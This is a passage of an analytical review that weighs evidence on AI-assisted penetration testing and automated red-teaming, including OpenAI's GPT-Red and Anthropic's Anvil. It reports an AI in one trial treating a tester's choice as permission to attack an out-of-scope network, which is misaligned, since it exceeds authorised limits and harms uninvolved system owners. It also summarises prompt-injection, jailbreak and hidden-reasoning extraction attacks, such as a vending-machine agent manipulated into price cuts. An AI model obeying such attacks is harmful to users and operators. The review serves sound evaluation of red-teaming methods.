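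These figures exclude the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. If one watcher cost $60 an hour, each version of ARTEMIS would cost about $130 per valid finding, more than a professional on an average salary would cost per finding. The watchers were students, who would cost less, and one person might be able to watch several agents. Whether the agents save money depends heavily on how closely someone has to watch them.

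People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-access device with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface and reported only lesser problems with the device. No professional got into an older server whose login page modern browsers refused to load, but both versions of ARTEMIS did because they worked from the command line. ARTEMIS also followed up leads as soon as they appeared, with up to eight models working at once, whereas one professional noted a promising server and never went back to it.

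Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. It found each one at one or more hint levels, which suggests it had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them.

The test was easier than a real one because the IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. It was harder because testers had ten hours, while professionals usually have one or two weeks. A short test may also favor software that can pursue several leads at once. Lin and colleagues had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. They were also evaluating their own agent, and they designed a second version of its software after comparing its approach with that of one of the professionals. If the ranked runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited from a person's work on the same network.

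### Testers with and without AI help

Both studies measured how well software performs in place of a person, but most claims of time saved are about people working with software. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for research, typically randomized trials, on how AI changes people's performance compared with the status quo.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a trial with 40 penetration testers. They matched the testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with AI. The AI was a DeepSeek model running in Claude Code, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Testers could reach only the network's outer part from outside, so they had to break into that first.

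| Result after eight hours | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings for experts to check | 411 | 139 |
| Valid findings | 306 | 112 |
| Valid findings per tester, mean (median) | 15.3 (14) | 5.6 (2) |
| Distinct valid findings in the group | 104 | 62 |
| Testers with findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | 505 | 8 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI made more valid findings and scored higher for severity. This is strong evidence that the AI helped, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the better testers all ended up in the AI group. Still, the highest individual score, 158, came from a tester without AI, while the best score with AI was 135.

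Everyone worked for eight hours, so the trial measured extra output, and time savings have to be inferred from it. Each valid finding took about 31 minutes of testing with AI and 86 minutes without, a 2.7-fold difference. These figures exclude the time experts spent checking candidate findings. If each check took an hour, total labor per valid finding would be about 1.9 hours with AI and 2.7 hours without, reducing the gain to 1.4-fold. The AI cost about 5 percent of what the testers were paid.

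Yu and colleagues also ran the same AI once on its own for eight hours. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average tester with AI, but none were on the internal network. Testers could get further by steering the AI. For example, when it stalled on one target, a tester moved it to another that led inside, while the AI on its own kept working on the first. The AI alone therefore did better on the number of findings, but testers with AI did better on how far the attack got. One run isn't enough to say how often the AI would get stuck without help.

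The AI also led people to work in similar ways. Of the 13 testers with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two testers without AI got in through a gateway that nobody in the AI group managed to exploit. The group without AI made 16 findings that the AI group missed, and experts rated 11 of these high or critical.

The two groups had 46 distinct findings in common, so the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 104 × 62 ÷ 46, or about 140 vulnerabilities. Together the groups found 120, which leaves an estimated 20 that both missed. The AI's solo run found eight that neither group had, so at least some of those 20 were real.

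Working outside the permitted scope is a serious fault in a tester, because the owners of systems outside it may not have agreed to an attack. Of the 20 testers with AI, 15 went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI. Four testers took 87 percent of the AI group's 505 out-of-scope actions. In one case, the AI suggested a forbidden network, the tester selected that option, and the AI treated the choice as permission.

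The trial used one network and one AI system, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others. The control group also worked without AI tools, which is becoming rare. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience and found that 95 percent had used AI tools for it in the previous year. Testers who suddenly lose their usual tools may do worse than testers who never had them, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

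### How much depends on skill and timing

A larger randomized trial found much weaker effects among less skilled people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) studied 157 participants for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The study was about how much AI helps would-be attackers, but its tasks resemble those of a penetration tester. Half the participants had access to AI as they attempted three exercises, each requiring a series of attacks.

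The differences in completion rates were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Among those who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The speed comparison also excludes everyone who failed, so if AI helps slow workers finish when they would otherwise have given up, including them lowers the AI group's average speed.

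The two trials don't necessarily conflict. Yu and colleagues recruited people with penetration testing experience and gave them an AI agent that could carry out the work. Aguirre and colleagues studied less skilled people using 2025 chatbots, which refused requests from half of the people in the AI group.

Their result was also a poor guide to current tools only a month after its publication. In Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, some of the same researchers gave the exercises to Claude Code with newer models. It solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, and a person stepped in only when a process froze. The new test had no human control group, so it shows what the AI can do with little help but doesn't measure how much it improves a person's work.

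Skill also mattered in a related task. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts trying to work out how a program functions without its source code, a common step in looking for security flaws. With AI help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98 percent, matching the experts' rate. Understanding a program is only one step toward finding a flaw in it, so this gain doesn't translate directly into findings per hour.

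### Contests in which teams choose their own tools

Hacking contests have many more participants but no random assignment. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives two different figures for the AI-assisted teams' advantage. One is a solve rate 3.2 times as high, and the other is 27 percent against 16 percent, or 1.7 times as high.

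The smaller figure covers only teams that solved at least one challenge, which excludes more than half of the human-only teams but only about a quarter of the AI-assisted teams. The larger figure is an average of the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge that hardly anyone solved counts as much as any other. For example, if AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40 percent of the time and another 5 percent, while human-only teams solve them 20 percent and 1 percent of the time, the ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. But the AI-assisted teams solve only 2.1 times as many challenges per team.

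The figures for speed are also unclear. Hack The Box compares median times among teams that solved each challenge and finds the AI-assisted teams 43 percent faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Both could be true, since a few very slow teams can raise the mean without much effect on the median. According to IT Brief New Zealand, weaker teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower than comparable teams without it, and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Among the top 5 percent, AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

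The contest's main weakness as evidence is that teams chose whether to use AI. In a 2026 contest run by the same company, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner, and rankings can't separate that from the effect of the tools. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using random assignment.

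### The missing trial for AI models

No randomized trial appears to have compared people red-teaming an AI model with and without AI help. Evidence from penetration testing is an imperfect substitute. A network weakness usually remains until someone repairs it, and a tester can demonstrate it by gaining access, whereas a jailbreak may work on only one attempt in ten, and a judge then has to decide whether the reply is harmful. Checking could therefore take a different share of the work in red-teaming, and AI help could save more or less time than in penetration testing.

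Comparing human testers with automated ones doesn't measure how many hours a developer's red-teamers would save by using an automated tool. The tool may find failures the team would have found anyway, or it may free the team to look for failures the tool misses. To measure the saving, researchers would have to randomly assign experienced red-teamers to work with or without the tool on the same model, then compare their confirmed findings per person-hour.

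## What AI laboratories report about their own automated red-teamers

OpenAI and Anthropic each published results in 2026 in which its own automated red-teamer outperformed human testers. Unlike outsiders, AI companies can attack a model before its release, switch its safeguards on and off, and train the red-teamer against it. But they also choose the test, supply the automated red-teamer, and judge whether it beat the human testers.

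### GPT-Red and a public competition

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated red-teamer that the company trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to find failures in a browser agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, learns by self-play, training alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

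OpenAI says this forces GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, but it gives no measure of diversity. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, diversity fell by nearly 40 percent when attacker and defender adapted to each other, so the claim needs evidence. OpenAI used about as much computing to train GPT-Red as in some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage in which a developer shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from text.

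OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios by copying the test environments from a public prompt injection competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a prize pool of $40,000, making 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read. The attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, one of the 13 models, in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

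GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer than 9,000 of the 271,588 attempts, about 3 percent of the total and fewer than any other model. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for a verdict, and only submitted attempts could count as successes.

The human figure of 13 percent is hard to reconcile with the competition's own results. Dziemian and colleagues found that participants together broke at least 35 percent of scenarios on every model, with the lowest share on Claude Opus 4.5 (13 of 37). OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have used only some of the scenarios, or averaged over individuals instead of pooling them. It may also have replayed the human attacks on its copy, where some would have failed. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many didn't work a second time. If the comparable human figure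 is 35 percent or more, GPT-Red broke at most 2.4 times as many scenarios as people did, instead of 6.5 times.

The gap could also come partly from the number of attempts. If every scenario were equally hard and every attempt had the same chance of success, a tester who breaks 13 percent of scenarios could break 84 percent by making about 13 times as many attempts, with no gain in skill (ln 0.16 ÷ ln 0.87 = 13.2). Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so the multiple would probably be larger, but software can easily make hundreds of times as many attempts as a person. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of GPT-Red's lead comes from better attacks and how much from more attempts without knowing its query budget.

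GPT-Red also had more experience with this kind of target, because it had trained against OpenAI's models. An early version had found a class of attack, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. The human competitors saw each model under a random name, but they used attacks also called "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3 percent across all models. The organizers share the attacks on each company's models with that company. OpenAI states that the competition's scenarios and goals differ from those in GPT-Red's training, but doesn't mention whether the training included any of the human attacks.

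### How a success rate became a claim of speed

OpenAI doesn't report the hours, cost or query budget for either side of its comparison. In the same post, it argues that human red-teaming is slow to design and run and can't produce enough attacks for training. Some press accounts combine this argument with the comparison's result. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* says GPT-Red works "at machine speed". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) says it runs "far more attacks than any team could by hand". The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the two percentages correctly, but its headline claims that the method works "better than humans ever did".

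GPT-Red broke 84 percent of scenarios, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly it did so. The comparison with people also leaves out the number of attacks. If GPT-Red made far more attempts than people, as SiliconANGLE's description suggests, the success rates are harder to compare.

OpenAI's only claim about efficiency comes from a different test, in which GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 model instructed to attack each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure a model's work. No people took part, so the test didn't measure how much human time GPT-Red saves.

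In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering an item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50, and canceling another customer's order. This is good evidence that its attacks can carry over from a simulation to a live system, but this test also had no human attacker for comparison.

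OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05 percent of the GPT-Red prompt injections that OpenAI classes as direct. This rate is per attempt, while the 84 percent is per scenario and comes from indirect injections, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. At 0.05 percent per attempt, an attacker with about 3,700 independent attempts at each scenario would still succeed in 84 percent of scenarios. Because OpenAI trained and tested the model with the same attacker, the low rate is weaker evidence about attackers who work differently.

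### Anthropic's goal and how it judged Anvil

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a goal from February 19, 2026, to develop an internal method by January 1, 2027 that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The method was to work against the classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. To judge whether it had met the goal, Anthropic was to assess in a report whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

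On October 6, 2026, Anthropic judged that its Anvil system had met the February goal. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, each of which attacks a guarded model, reads the reply and adjusts its next request. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company compared Anvil with bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11 on its biological weapons classifiers. The goal also covered chemical weapons, which the reported comparison leaves out.

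Later results cover two more kinds of test. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an account of Anthropic's November report by the Chinese technology site 智东西, gives most of the details.

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons classifiers: 8 questions on each of 3 classifiers | Best submissions from bounties lasting weeks to months | More severe jailbreak in 23 of 24 pairs, equal in 1, within 24 to 48 hours |
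| Cyber tasks: 6 tasks on each of 4 model endpoints | 11 breaks reported in 22 pairs, of which Anthropic accepted 2 | Breaks in all 24 pairs, the first in each after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

The "weeks" and "hours" in the first row are clock times. In one of the bounties, people worked a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks, equivalent to about one and a half full-time employees. Twenty people working full time could have put in the same hours in under three days. They might not have found anything more, but the seven weeks reflect how Anthropic organized the bounty as well as how hard the problem was. Similarly, running twice as many Anvil sessions at once could shorten the wait without reducing the cost.

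People also had limited success in the 430-hour bounty, finding a highly severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three. They apparently found none for the other four, so any jailbreak Anvil found there would have beaten the human result. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper on an earlier Anthropic classifier system, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

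智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average at the same number of requests, so its lead did not come only from making more attempts. Anthropic also compared universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on many questions with small changes. Three of Anvil's did better than the two best human candidates from the latest bounty, both on average and in the worst case.

The 24 pairs come from eight questions, each tried on three classifiers, so their results are probably not independent. An attack that gets past one classifier may well get past the next generation, and a question that people find hard on one will probably be hard on the others. If two testers were equally good and all 24 results were independent, a given tester would win at least 23 about once or twice in a million trials. If the three results for each question always went the same way, a given tester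 would win all 24 once in 256 trials. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two figures.

A tester who wins or draws 24 out of 24 independent contests probably does so at least 88 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence. For eight out of eight, the lower limit falls to 69 percent. Both figures support Anthropic's claim that Anvil did better than people on these questions, but they don't extend to other subjects, because all eight questions concern biological weapons and Anthropic didn't draw them at random from everything an attacker might ask.

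### Requests to the first finding

The ratio of 235 in the Chinese account's headline comes from the tests on hidden reasoning. Anthropic's models reason before they answer, and classifiers try to stop them from revealing that reasoning. The ratio is the experts' 102,200 requests divided by Anvil's 435, but each number comes from a single event.

The number of requests needed for a first success varies widely by chance. If each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a tester needs 1,000 requests on average, but has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding within 51 and about a 5 percent chance of needing more than 3,000. For two equally good testers, the chance that the second needs at least r times as many requests as the first is 1 ÷ (1 + r), which is 2.5 percent when r is 39. A 95 percent interval leaves out 2.5 percent at each end, so the interval for Anvil's advantage runs from 235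 ÷ 39 to 235 × 39, or about 6 to 9,000.

Anvil was therefore very probably more efficient per request, but the data are consistent with both a tenfold and a thousandfold advantage. The calculation also assumes a constant chance of success, which is crude when both sides learn as they go.

In the same tests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first finding. If the experts were working on the same tasks, the ratio of successes is at least 38 to 1 for an equal number of requests. This ratio still depends on a single human success, but Anvil's side of it no longer depends on how early it happened to get its first success.

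The experts' requests were almost certainly automated as well. The experts sent about 2.04 million requests in total and took just over 27 hours to reach their first finding, at a rate of about 3,800 requests an hour, or one a second, which is too fast for anyone to type. The ratio of 235 therefore seems to compare two automated searches, one directed by people and one by Claude. People who run a script have little reason to limit the number of requests. Anvil's count of 435 also leaves out the computing that Claude used to decide what to send. According to Anthropic, the worst leaks on each side were about equally severe, and Anvil's advantage was in efficiency and scale.

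### Types of attack

Anthropic also compared the methods that people and Anvil used on the biological questions. Researchers sampled attacks from both, and Claude sorted them into 54 types. The people's attacks covered 48 types (89 percent) and Anvil's covered 36 (67 percent). Of the 54 types, 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the people's and 6 only in Anvil's.

Anvil had a higher average score than people on 21 of the 30 types that both used. The types that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used. A company that replaced its bounty with Anvil would lose a third of the known types, though mostly weaker ones. Anvil's findings are therefore "more substantial in aggregate" if the measure is severity, but not if it is breadth, since people covered more types.

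The capture-recapture formula estimates the total number of types as 48 × 36 ÷ 30, or about 58, so roughly four remain that neither side used. This is best treated as a minimum because researchers can give Anvil starting strategies, and any that came from earlier human attacks would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. Claude worked from samples, so some of the 18 types that only people seemed to use may appear in Anvil's other sessions.

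### Cyber tasks and the definition of a break

In the cyber tests, the target model had to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without triggering its safeguards. Outside experts tried 22 of the 24 pairs of task and endpoint and reported breaking 11, or 50 percent. Anthropic reviewed their records and disallowed nine of the breaks, which left two, or 9 percent. In the disallowed breaks, the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's definition of a break requires the target model to complete every step itself.

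The stricter definition makes sense for measuring what a safeguard lets through, but it is less suited to measuring danger, because a real attacker would use any model that helped. Anvil broke all 24 pairs under the strict definition. Its success rate is twice the experts' under their own definition and eleven times theirs under Anthropic's stricter one. If the experts didn't know the stricter rule while they were working, they had no reason to avoid a second model, and they might have managed some of the nine breaks without one.

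A comparison between Anvil and Anthropic's previous automated red-teamer avoids most of these problems. Both are software, and they attempted the same 124 cyber tasks on similar budgets. Anvil completed 118 (95 percent) and the older system 75 (60 percent). This improvement is large, though far smaller than a factor of 235, and it is better evidence of progress in automation than of how automated systems compare with people. The older system could back up in a conversation and try again, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complicated strategies.

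Anvil can also measure how much a safeguard slows an attacker down. Most cyber tasks took it between 100 and 1,000 messages with safeguards off, and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. This is more useful to a developer than a list of successful attacks, because Anvil eventually succeeded at nearly everything, so a pass-or-fail score would have made the safeguards look worthless.

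### Access, starting strategies and staff time

An attacker who can see a classifier's score can tell when a rejected request came close to getting through, whereas one who sees only a refusal has to guess. If Anvil could read the scores and the bounty participants couldn't, some of its advantage came from that access. An outside attacker wouldn't have it, so the time Anvil takes may also understate how long the safeguards would withstand attack in practice.

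Anvil's own model has to run without safeguards. When Anthropic turned them on, they blocked 97 percent of the red-teaming sessions, 85 percent of them at the first request. They would presumably also block a bounty participant who asked an ordinary Claude account for help. Anvil also does better when Anthropic builds it on a stronger Claude model. A comparison between Anvil and people therefore partly measures the advantage of having a frontier model without safeguards.

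Anvil may also have benefited from the earlier human work. Anthropic judged its goal met less than four weeks after the last bounty ended, and its staff had the human submissions. If they used those submissions to choose Anvil's starting strategies, some of the 430 hours should count as part of the effort Anvil required. This would be a sensible way to run a red team, but it would mean Anvil saved fewer hours than it appears to have.

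The times for Anvil exclude the hours staff spent building it, choosing its starting strategies and checking its findings. Suppose, for illustration, that three engineers spent six months on it, or about 3,000 hours. Anvil would have to replace seven bounties of 430 hours each before it saved any labor. A company that tests every new model and classifier could reach that point quickly, but one with a single product and one release a year might never reach it.

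### Reusing earlier attacks

Anthropic reports its clearest time saving for a narrower task, comparing versions of the classifier that protects hidden reasoning. It built a regression set, a collection of earlier tests to rerun after each change, from 79 sessions that each pair a task with a strategy that had worked before. Using this set cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and ranked the classifiers in the same order as the old method. Most claims of a speed-up don't show that the old and new methods do the same job and agree.

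The regression set measures how many requests Anvil needs before half the sessions produce a substantial leak. For Opus 5.5, this number rose from 2,631 with an early classifier to 9,003 with the current one, and for Fable 5.1 it rose from 1,254 to 3,764. Anvil therefore needed three to three and a half times as many requests against the newer classifiers. When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of old attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5 to 0.4 percent, an almost 80-fold improvement. This large difference is a good reason to distrust replayed attacks as a measure of safety, since a new defense hinders an attacker who can adapt much less than it reduces the success of fixed attacks.

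Anthropic also reports that the share of real users' attempts that extracted hidden reasoning fell from 18.6 to 8.1 percent on Opus 5 and from 33.8 percent to zero on Fable 5.1. It made other changes to its defenses in the same period and doesn't credit the whole decline to Anvil.

A saved set of tests becomes less informative as developers use it to guide their repairs. Skye and Eam (2026) encountered this problem in an experiment inspired by Anvil, reported in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave an AI agent 12 hours to repair a small model whose safety training had been removed. The agent could test its repairs on 338 questions as often as it liked, but had no access to another 337 until it had chosen a final version. On the second set, harmful help fell from 470 of 663 judgments to 1. But the repaired model also refused 25 of 348 harmless requests, or 7 percent, exceeding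 the five-percentage-point limit the agent had been given. Results from Anthropic's 79 sessions could be misleading in a similar way if its engineers tuned a classifier until it passed them.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic has also released two open-source tools, Petri and Bloom, that test models for misconduct such as deception or sabotage. Petri, released in October 2025, takes a researcher's description of a situation, has one model act it out with the target model, and has another score the conversation. Anthropic said that testing an idea this way takes "minutes of hands-on effort". That covers only the researcher's initial work, not the computing or any time spent reading conversations afterward. Bloom, released in December 2025, measures how often a single behavior occurs by generating many situations that might bring it out. Anthropic said it designed and produced evaluations of four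 behaviors in a few days, but did not say how long the same work would take by hand.

For Bloom, Anthropic staff also scored 40 conversations themselves and compared their scores with those of 11 models acting as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the staff, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 means identical order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the 95 percent interval for the best judge runs from about 0.75 to 0.93, and picking the best of 11 makes its result look slightly better than it is. A judge can also rank conversations perfectly but score them all too high, in which case a developer who counts the conversations above some threshold would count too many failures.

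## Case studies and usage records from makers of testing tools

Companies that build red-teaming tools often publish case studies that compare the time or cost of a test with a baseline, a much larger figure for doing it by hand. A baseline is measured if someone did the job by hand and recorded the time or cost. It is assumed if the author chose a plausible number, and missing if a report mentions "weeks" without saying how many or whose. Tool makers rarely pay for a measured baseline as Lin and colleagues did, who paid professionals $20,000 to test the same network as their agents, or about $408 for each distinct vulnerability found.

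### Microsoft's "hours instead of weeks"

Microsoft released PyRIT, a free red-teaming toolkit, in February 2024. The user supplies some harmful prompts, and PyRIT uses a language model to write more, sends them to the system under test and scores the replies. In its announcement, Microsoft (2024) called efficiency the toolkit's biggest advantage so far and gave one example. While testing one of the company's Copilot assistants, its red team picked a category of harm, generated several thousand prompts and scored the replies "in the matter of hours instead of weeks".

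Microsoft gave no further evidence for the claim. It didn't say how many hours or weeks it meant, how many people took part, how many failures they confirmed, or whether anyone had done a similar exercise by hand, which would have provided a baseline.

A rough check suggests that "weeks" is reasonable for that many prompts. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 completed at least ten conversations an hour. At that pace, 3,000 prompts would take one person up to 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. But a manual team probably wouldn't write 3,000 prompts for one category of harm. If it understood the weakness after 100 prompts and stopped, it would need about ten hours, so both methods would take hours.

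Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft later wrote in *PyRIT* (2024) that the toolkit finds vulnerabilities in significantly less time than manual testing, again without giving timings. They do report that the red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing Phi-3, a family of small open models, before its release, even though the team used PyRIT throughout. This was a bigger job than the Copilot exercise, with 15 categories of harm, both text and image models, and several versions of each to test as developers made repairs. People also carried out some of the longer conversations by hand. Yet the team reports only "over a thousand" prompts for Phi-3, fewer than in the Copilot exercise, which took hours, so the number of prompts is a poor guide to how long a campaign takes.

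Microsoft's announcement of PyRIT says that manual testing is often necessary to find blind spots, and the company never presented the tool as a replacement for people. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a later account of work by the team behind PyRIT, argues for automation mainly because it improves coverage. Software can try more kinds of attack and repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely a failure is.

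### Dreadnode's three hours

Two years later, the security company Dreadnode made a similar claim for an AI agent that runs tests on request. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) is subtitled "From Weeks to Hours". The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack strategies, writes the code, runs the attacks, scores the replies and produces a report.

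In the paper's case study, an operator tested Llama Scout, an open model Meta released in April 2025, against 68 harmful goals. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours of clock time. Each attack applied one strategy to one goal and took about 11 attempts on average. The agent made 7,727 of these attempts, which the paper calls trials.

Dreadnode measured the three hours but not the weeks that its 2026 paper says operators spend assembling tests with software libraries such as PyRIT. Microsoft had said in 2024 that PyRIT itself cut weeks of work to hours. Both claims could be true, because Microsoft's hours covered generating and scoring prompts, while Dreadnode's weeks include writing and rewriting the code around them. But nobody can check either claim without a stated start and finish for the work being timed. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally evaluated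 how well the agent chooses strategies, which would take controlled experiments with expert operators. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, nobody has yet formally compared the agent with human experts.

The three-hour test was also small. The agent used three attack strategies and five ways of presenting a prompt, including leaving it unchanged, from a catalog of more than 450. Dheekonda and colleagues say, based on internal work they don't describe, that a comprehensive assessment takes days. If "weeks" means three working weeks, or 120 hours, then a three-hour test is a 40-fold speed-up, but an assessment that takes five working days is only a threefold one. The second comparison is fairer if the weeks also refer to a comprehensive assessment.

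### Why attack counts are not findings

The 7,727 trials measure how much work the software did, not how much it discovered. Dreadnode also reports 573 findings, which it divides by the 674 attacks to get its headline success rate of 85 percent. But the paper sorts the same attacks in two ways, and the totals don't match.

| By outcome | Number | By severity | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 401 | Critical | 232 |
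| Partial compliance | 20 | High | 141 |
| Refusal | 253 | Medium | 48 |
| | | Low | 152 |
| Total | 674 | Total | 573 |

The critical, high and medium findings add up to 421, exactly the number of jailbreaks and partial successes combined, so the 152 low-severity findings are almost certainly refusals. Without them, the success rate is 62 percent, or 59 percent if only full jailbreaks count.

The success rates for individual strategies raise a similar problem. Two are 100 percent and the third is 96 percent, so the overall rate of 85 percent can't be their average. The strategy rates may be based on goals instead of attacks, in which case a goal would count as a success if one of several tries worked.

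The 401 jailbreaks come from 68 goals, so the agent reached each goal about six times on average, by different routes. They are therefore not 401 separate weaknesses, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

The severity ratings are also less informative than they look, because the software derives them from the category of the goal and how fully the model complied. A job advertisement with gendered language, for example, got the highest possible score and a "high" rating. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dreadnode's platform lets people correct these judgments, but the paper doesn't report how many were reviewed. At five minutes each, reviewing all 573 would take about 48 hours, sixteen times as long as the test.

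### Who automates on Crucible

Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a free website where people practice attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a language model to reveal a piece of text it is supposed to keep secret. Users can type into a chat window or send requests from a program.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Unlike the claims about weeks of work, this study has data on both manual and automated attempts. It measures success per case, where a case is everything one user did on one challenge.

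| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| of which automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| of which both | 187 | 63.1% |

"Automation" here means any program that sends requests, including a simple script that tries one variation after another. The paper says that only 5.2 percent of users automated, but this figure matches the share of cases (347 of about 6,627), not of users.

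Users didn't report whether they had used automation, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from the logs. They divided the activity into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. A session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. For less obvious sessions, they trained a classifier, sent the ones it marked as suspicious to two language models, and counted a session as automated if either model flagged it. GPT-4o flagged 881 sessions and Claude 3.7 flagged 580, so Claude left at least a third of the sessions GPT-4o flagged unflagged. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labeled some manual sessions as automated.

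This method partly sorts people by persistence. Someone who sends 1,001 requests in a session always counts as automated and has had many more chances to succeed than someone who gives up after three tries, who always counts as a manual failure. Only 2 percent of attempts worked, and the median user made 18 attempts across all challenges, so many of the manual cases must come from people who gave up early. Comparing automated users with equally persistent manual users would probably narrow the gap.

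Users who automated their attacks likely also differed in skill from those who didn't, because users chose whether to automate, as the teams in Hack The Box's contests did. People who can write a program to attack a language model may also know more about how such models fail, and might have done better than average attacking by hand.

Users also chose when to automate, and they had little reason to write a script for a challenge that a few messages could solve. Automation was therefore more common on some hard challenges. It accounted for 1 percent of cases on the easiest challenge and 85 percent on one that involved a database. One user solved the database challenge on the 614th attempt, which is more attempts than most people would make by hand.

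However, the choice of challenges does not explain the 22-point gap in success rates. Weighting the paper's manual success rate for each challenge by how often people automated on that challenge gives an average of about 48 percent, almost the same as the actual manual rate of 47.6 percent. The gap must therefore come mostly from other sources, such as persistence, skill and the benefit of automation itself, which can't be separated using this data.

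The choice of challenges affects speed much more. Among solved cases, the median time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe manual solvers as 5.2 times faster, although these medians give a ratio of 7.7. They also point out that the comparison is biased, because easy challenges produce many quick manual solutions and few automated ones, so the medians cover different kinds of problem.

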